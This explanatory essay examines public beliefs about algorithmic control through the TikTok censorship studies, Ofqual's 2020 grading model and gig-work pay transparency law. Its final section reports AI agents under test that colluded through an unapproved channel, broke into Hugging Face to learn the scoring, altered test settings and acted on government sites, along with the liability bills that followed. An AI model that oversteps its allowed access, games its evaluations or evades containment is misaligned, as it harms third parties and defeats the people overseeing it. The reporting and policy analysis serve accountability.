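Eight academics checked the claims of censorship for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public videos with keywords such as "ice", "epstein" and "trump" alongside videos about recipes and the Oscars. New posts on every topic dropped almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage. Mentions of the immigration agency and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours later, and total views began to rebound. The outage explains the drop better than censorship does, because a censor would have no reason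 to hide recipes.

The researchers could not rule out censorship on a smaller scale. TikTok might have hidden a few posts, or only those that criticised Trump, without visibly changing the totals. They also could not study private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein". Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, told NPR that outsiders cannot check what TikTok says about changes to its algorithm (Michigan Public, 2026).

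Ibrahim and Girmay's study shows how easily even careful people can find a shadowban that isn't there. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. They first counted each hourly reading as separate evidence, as some earlier studies had, and found a gap between the two political sides. By that analysis, the odds of so large a gap arising by chance were less than one in 10 to the power of 140. But a video's readings are nearly the same from one hour to the next, so this was like asking one voter the same question 99 times and reporting a poll of 99 people. When they compared whole accounts instead, the gap disappeared.

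The accounts that seemed to suffer also had more followers. The study measured views per thousand followers, and TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the creator. For example, an account with 10 million followers and a million views gets 100 views per thousand followers, while one with 10,000 followers and 5,000 views gets 500, even if TikTok suppresses neither.

The study can rule out moderate or large suppression of one side among these accounts. It can't detect a small effect or the demotion of single posts. Too few accounts posted about immigration enforcement to say much about that topic. The researchers also chose the accounts by hand, so the result may not hold for TikTok as a whole.

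California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review on 27 January without waiting for such evidence, and asked the state's Department of Justice whether TikTok had broken California law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed posts critical of Trump, but did not elaborate, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). The tracking site Digital Policy Alert lists the review as "under deliberation" and shows nothing after the January announcement. California does not appear to have published a finding.

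Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok's Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* argues that Newsom was copying Texas and Florida from the opposite political side. That seems right about the law he might hope to enforce. But an official investigation is a better way to find out what happened than Florida's ban was, because investigators can demand internal records that outside researchers never see. The investigation helps the public only if they publish their findings. The academics would prefer a standing right for independent researchers to study the recommender system.

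False accusations may also do harm. The Good Authority researchers describe a "Suspect's Dividend", in which a company has less to lose by favouring the government if people will accuse it of doing so anyway.

Some of the distrust was well founded, although the censorship claims mostly were not. The joint venture planned to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data, so users were right to expect the feed to change. TikTok also rewrote its privacy policy. The old version allowed other companies in the corporate group remote access to user data only "as needed", and *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) found that the new one dropped this limit.

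### The "mutant algorithm"

When the British government cancelled exams in March 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual mostly set the teachers' grades aside. Its model took the school's results from previous years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned grades in the order of the teachers' rankings.

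Suppose 10% of a school's history pupils usually got an A and 30% a B. Ignoring the adjustment, in a class of 20 the top two pupils would get an A and the next six a B, even if their teachers thought five deserved an A. In very small classes, which are more common in private schools, pupils received the grades their teachers gave them.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and some said the system had marked them by postcode. The model did not use postcodes, but it did limit pupils' grades according to earlier results at their school. Schools in poorer areas tend to have weaker results, so the protesters were about right that the system was unfair, though slightly wrong about how it worked.

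The government gave way on 17 August and let pupils keep their teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. Nine days later, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, as Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020) reported. His phrase came too late to have caused the policy change, but it offered the public an explanation in which nobody had chosen the outcome.

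Ministers had told Ofqual to keep grades close to those of previous years as far as possible, and the model did. Sherwood points out in *Why ‘exams as usual’ are a bad idea* that algorithms "don't 'go mad' all by themselves". Trendall's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) reports that Kate Green, Labour's education spokeswoman, said ministers had "set out how they wanted the algorithm to work" and had ignored warnings.

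Officials and ministers blamed each other. In the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) debate, an MP quoted the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, as saying that Ofqual had put in place a system that people believed to be "fair and robust". The MP also quoted Ofqual's evidence that it had warned the department as early as 16 March that moderating teachers' estimates would be "challenging, if not impossible". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, accepted some of the blame, telling MPs it had been a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would ever accept calculated grades, according to Camden in the trade paper *FE Week*. By then the head of Ofqual had resigned and the government had removed the education department's top civil servant, while Williamson kept his job.

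For 2021, when the pandemic again stopped exams, Williamson promised to put "trust in teachers rather than algorithms". This solved the problem pupils had complained about, but blaming the algorithm misdescribed the cause, because clerks applying the same rule by hand would have produced the same grades. With or without software, the government had to choose between protecting the value of grades and trusting teachers' judgment of each pupil. Trusting teachers in 2020 led to grade inflation, with well over a third of A-level grades at A or A*, up from about a quarter the year before.

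### The right to know how an app sets pay

Gig workers suspect that apps punish them for refusing jobs and quote each of them a different price. Company records later showed that Uber drivers in the UK were largely right that the company was taking more of some fares. Workers in several countries have asked to see the rules that set their pay, and some have gone to court to get them. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and another ride-hailing firm, Ola, to give drivers more information about automated decisions. Uber argued that staff had reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court thought the staff's role in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic. Drivers who believed a machine had dismissed them were close to the truth, although Uber had decided how the machine would do it.

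The EU's Platform Work Directive became law in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms must also disclose the main factors in those decisions and how much each one counts, including how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. A person must make any decision to close or suspend an account. The worker can ask for written reasons and a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or their private conversations.

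The workers' theories alone do not explain this law. The European Commission's main concern when it proposed the law in December 2021 was employment status. It estimated that the EU had 28 million platform workers and that platforms might have wrongly classed up to 5.5 million of them as self-employed. Unions had campaigned on that question for years, and national courts had ruled on it many times. The directive makes it easier for workers to prove that they are employees. The demand to know how the software works was one part of a larger argument about pay and control.

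The transparency rules don't depend on any of the workers' theories being true. A courier who thinks refusing two orders stops offers for half an hour can ask whether refusals count and, if they don't, stop accepting bad trips. Florida's legislators, by contrast, wrote a prohibition based on their belief into the law.

Still, the rules may not settle the arguments. Popowski's experiment suggests that people struggle to predict a system that mixes many factors, even if they know some of them, so drivers may not be able to work out their next offer from a list of factors and their importance. Workers also have to trust that the list is complete. The suspicion that orders slow down just before a bonus would be hard to test from a company's own description of its software, and drivers' pooled records would be better evidence. More information also doesn't raise anyone's pay by itself. The deadline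 has only just passed, so it is too early to measure the rules' effects.

### Agents outside their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

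This case gives more support than any feed does to the belief that AI acts without human control, because no person chose the target. But OpenAI's staff chose to test hacking, wrote the scoring system, and built an enclosure that failed to contain the agents. The agents decided how to pursue a goal in a situation that people had set up, and courts are likely to see it that way too.

The companies, the press and officials differed over whom or what they described as the actor. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", a phrase that names no actor. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken "unintended" actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The description is probably accurate, but it leaves open who should have prevented the actions. Anthropic then cut off live internet access in all its internal tests, so it clearly regarded that access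 as its own to control.

A *Fortune* headline about "rogue AI incidents" put the fault on the machine. The Australian magazine *Information Age* put it on the company, with a headline about "OpenAI's Medicare breach" after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal. Both were about agents doing things that no one had asked for.

Officials mostly pursued the companies. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to incidents resulting from "the operations of OpenAI" and its models. In November the state sued OpenAI and alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, which makes the case about what people should have expected rather than about surprising machines. Similarly, after Claude sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia, the police called the two months it took to detect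 and report it "unacceptable".

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Transformer (2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a developer could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do it. The draft avoids the mistake of Johnson's phrase because it accepts that the software did something unplanned and still holds the developer responsible.

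The liability rule would fit the Hugging Face break-in well, because the victim was an outside company. It would do less about another incident in July, which harmed no third party. In that case, agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed the settings of a test. The MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release, but that wouldn't by itself stop a model from escaping during earlier tests. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies seems better suited to that problem, although most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Europe may have a similar gap. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

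Public belief probably influenced these bills less than it influenced Florida's law. Lawmakers had documented incidents to respond to, and in polls people blamed the companies more than any other party listed. The incidents cannot explain everything either, since members of Congress had already proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI in 2025. They may have affected what the bills say about liability more than whether the bills were written at all, but showing that would require comparing drafts from before and after July.
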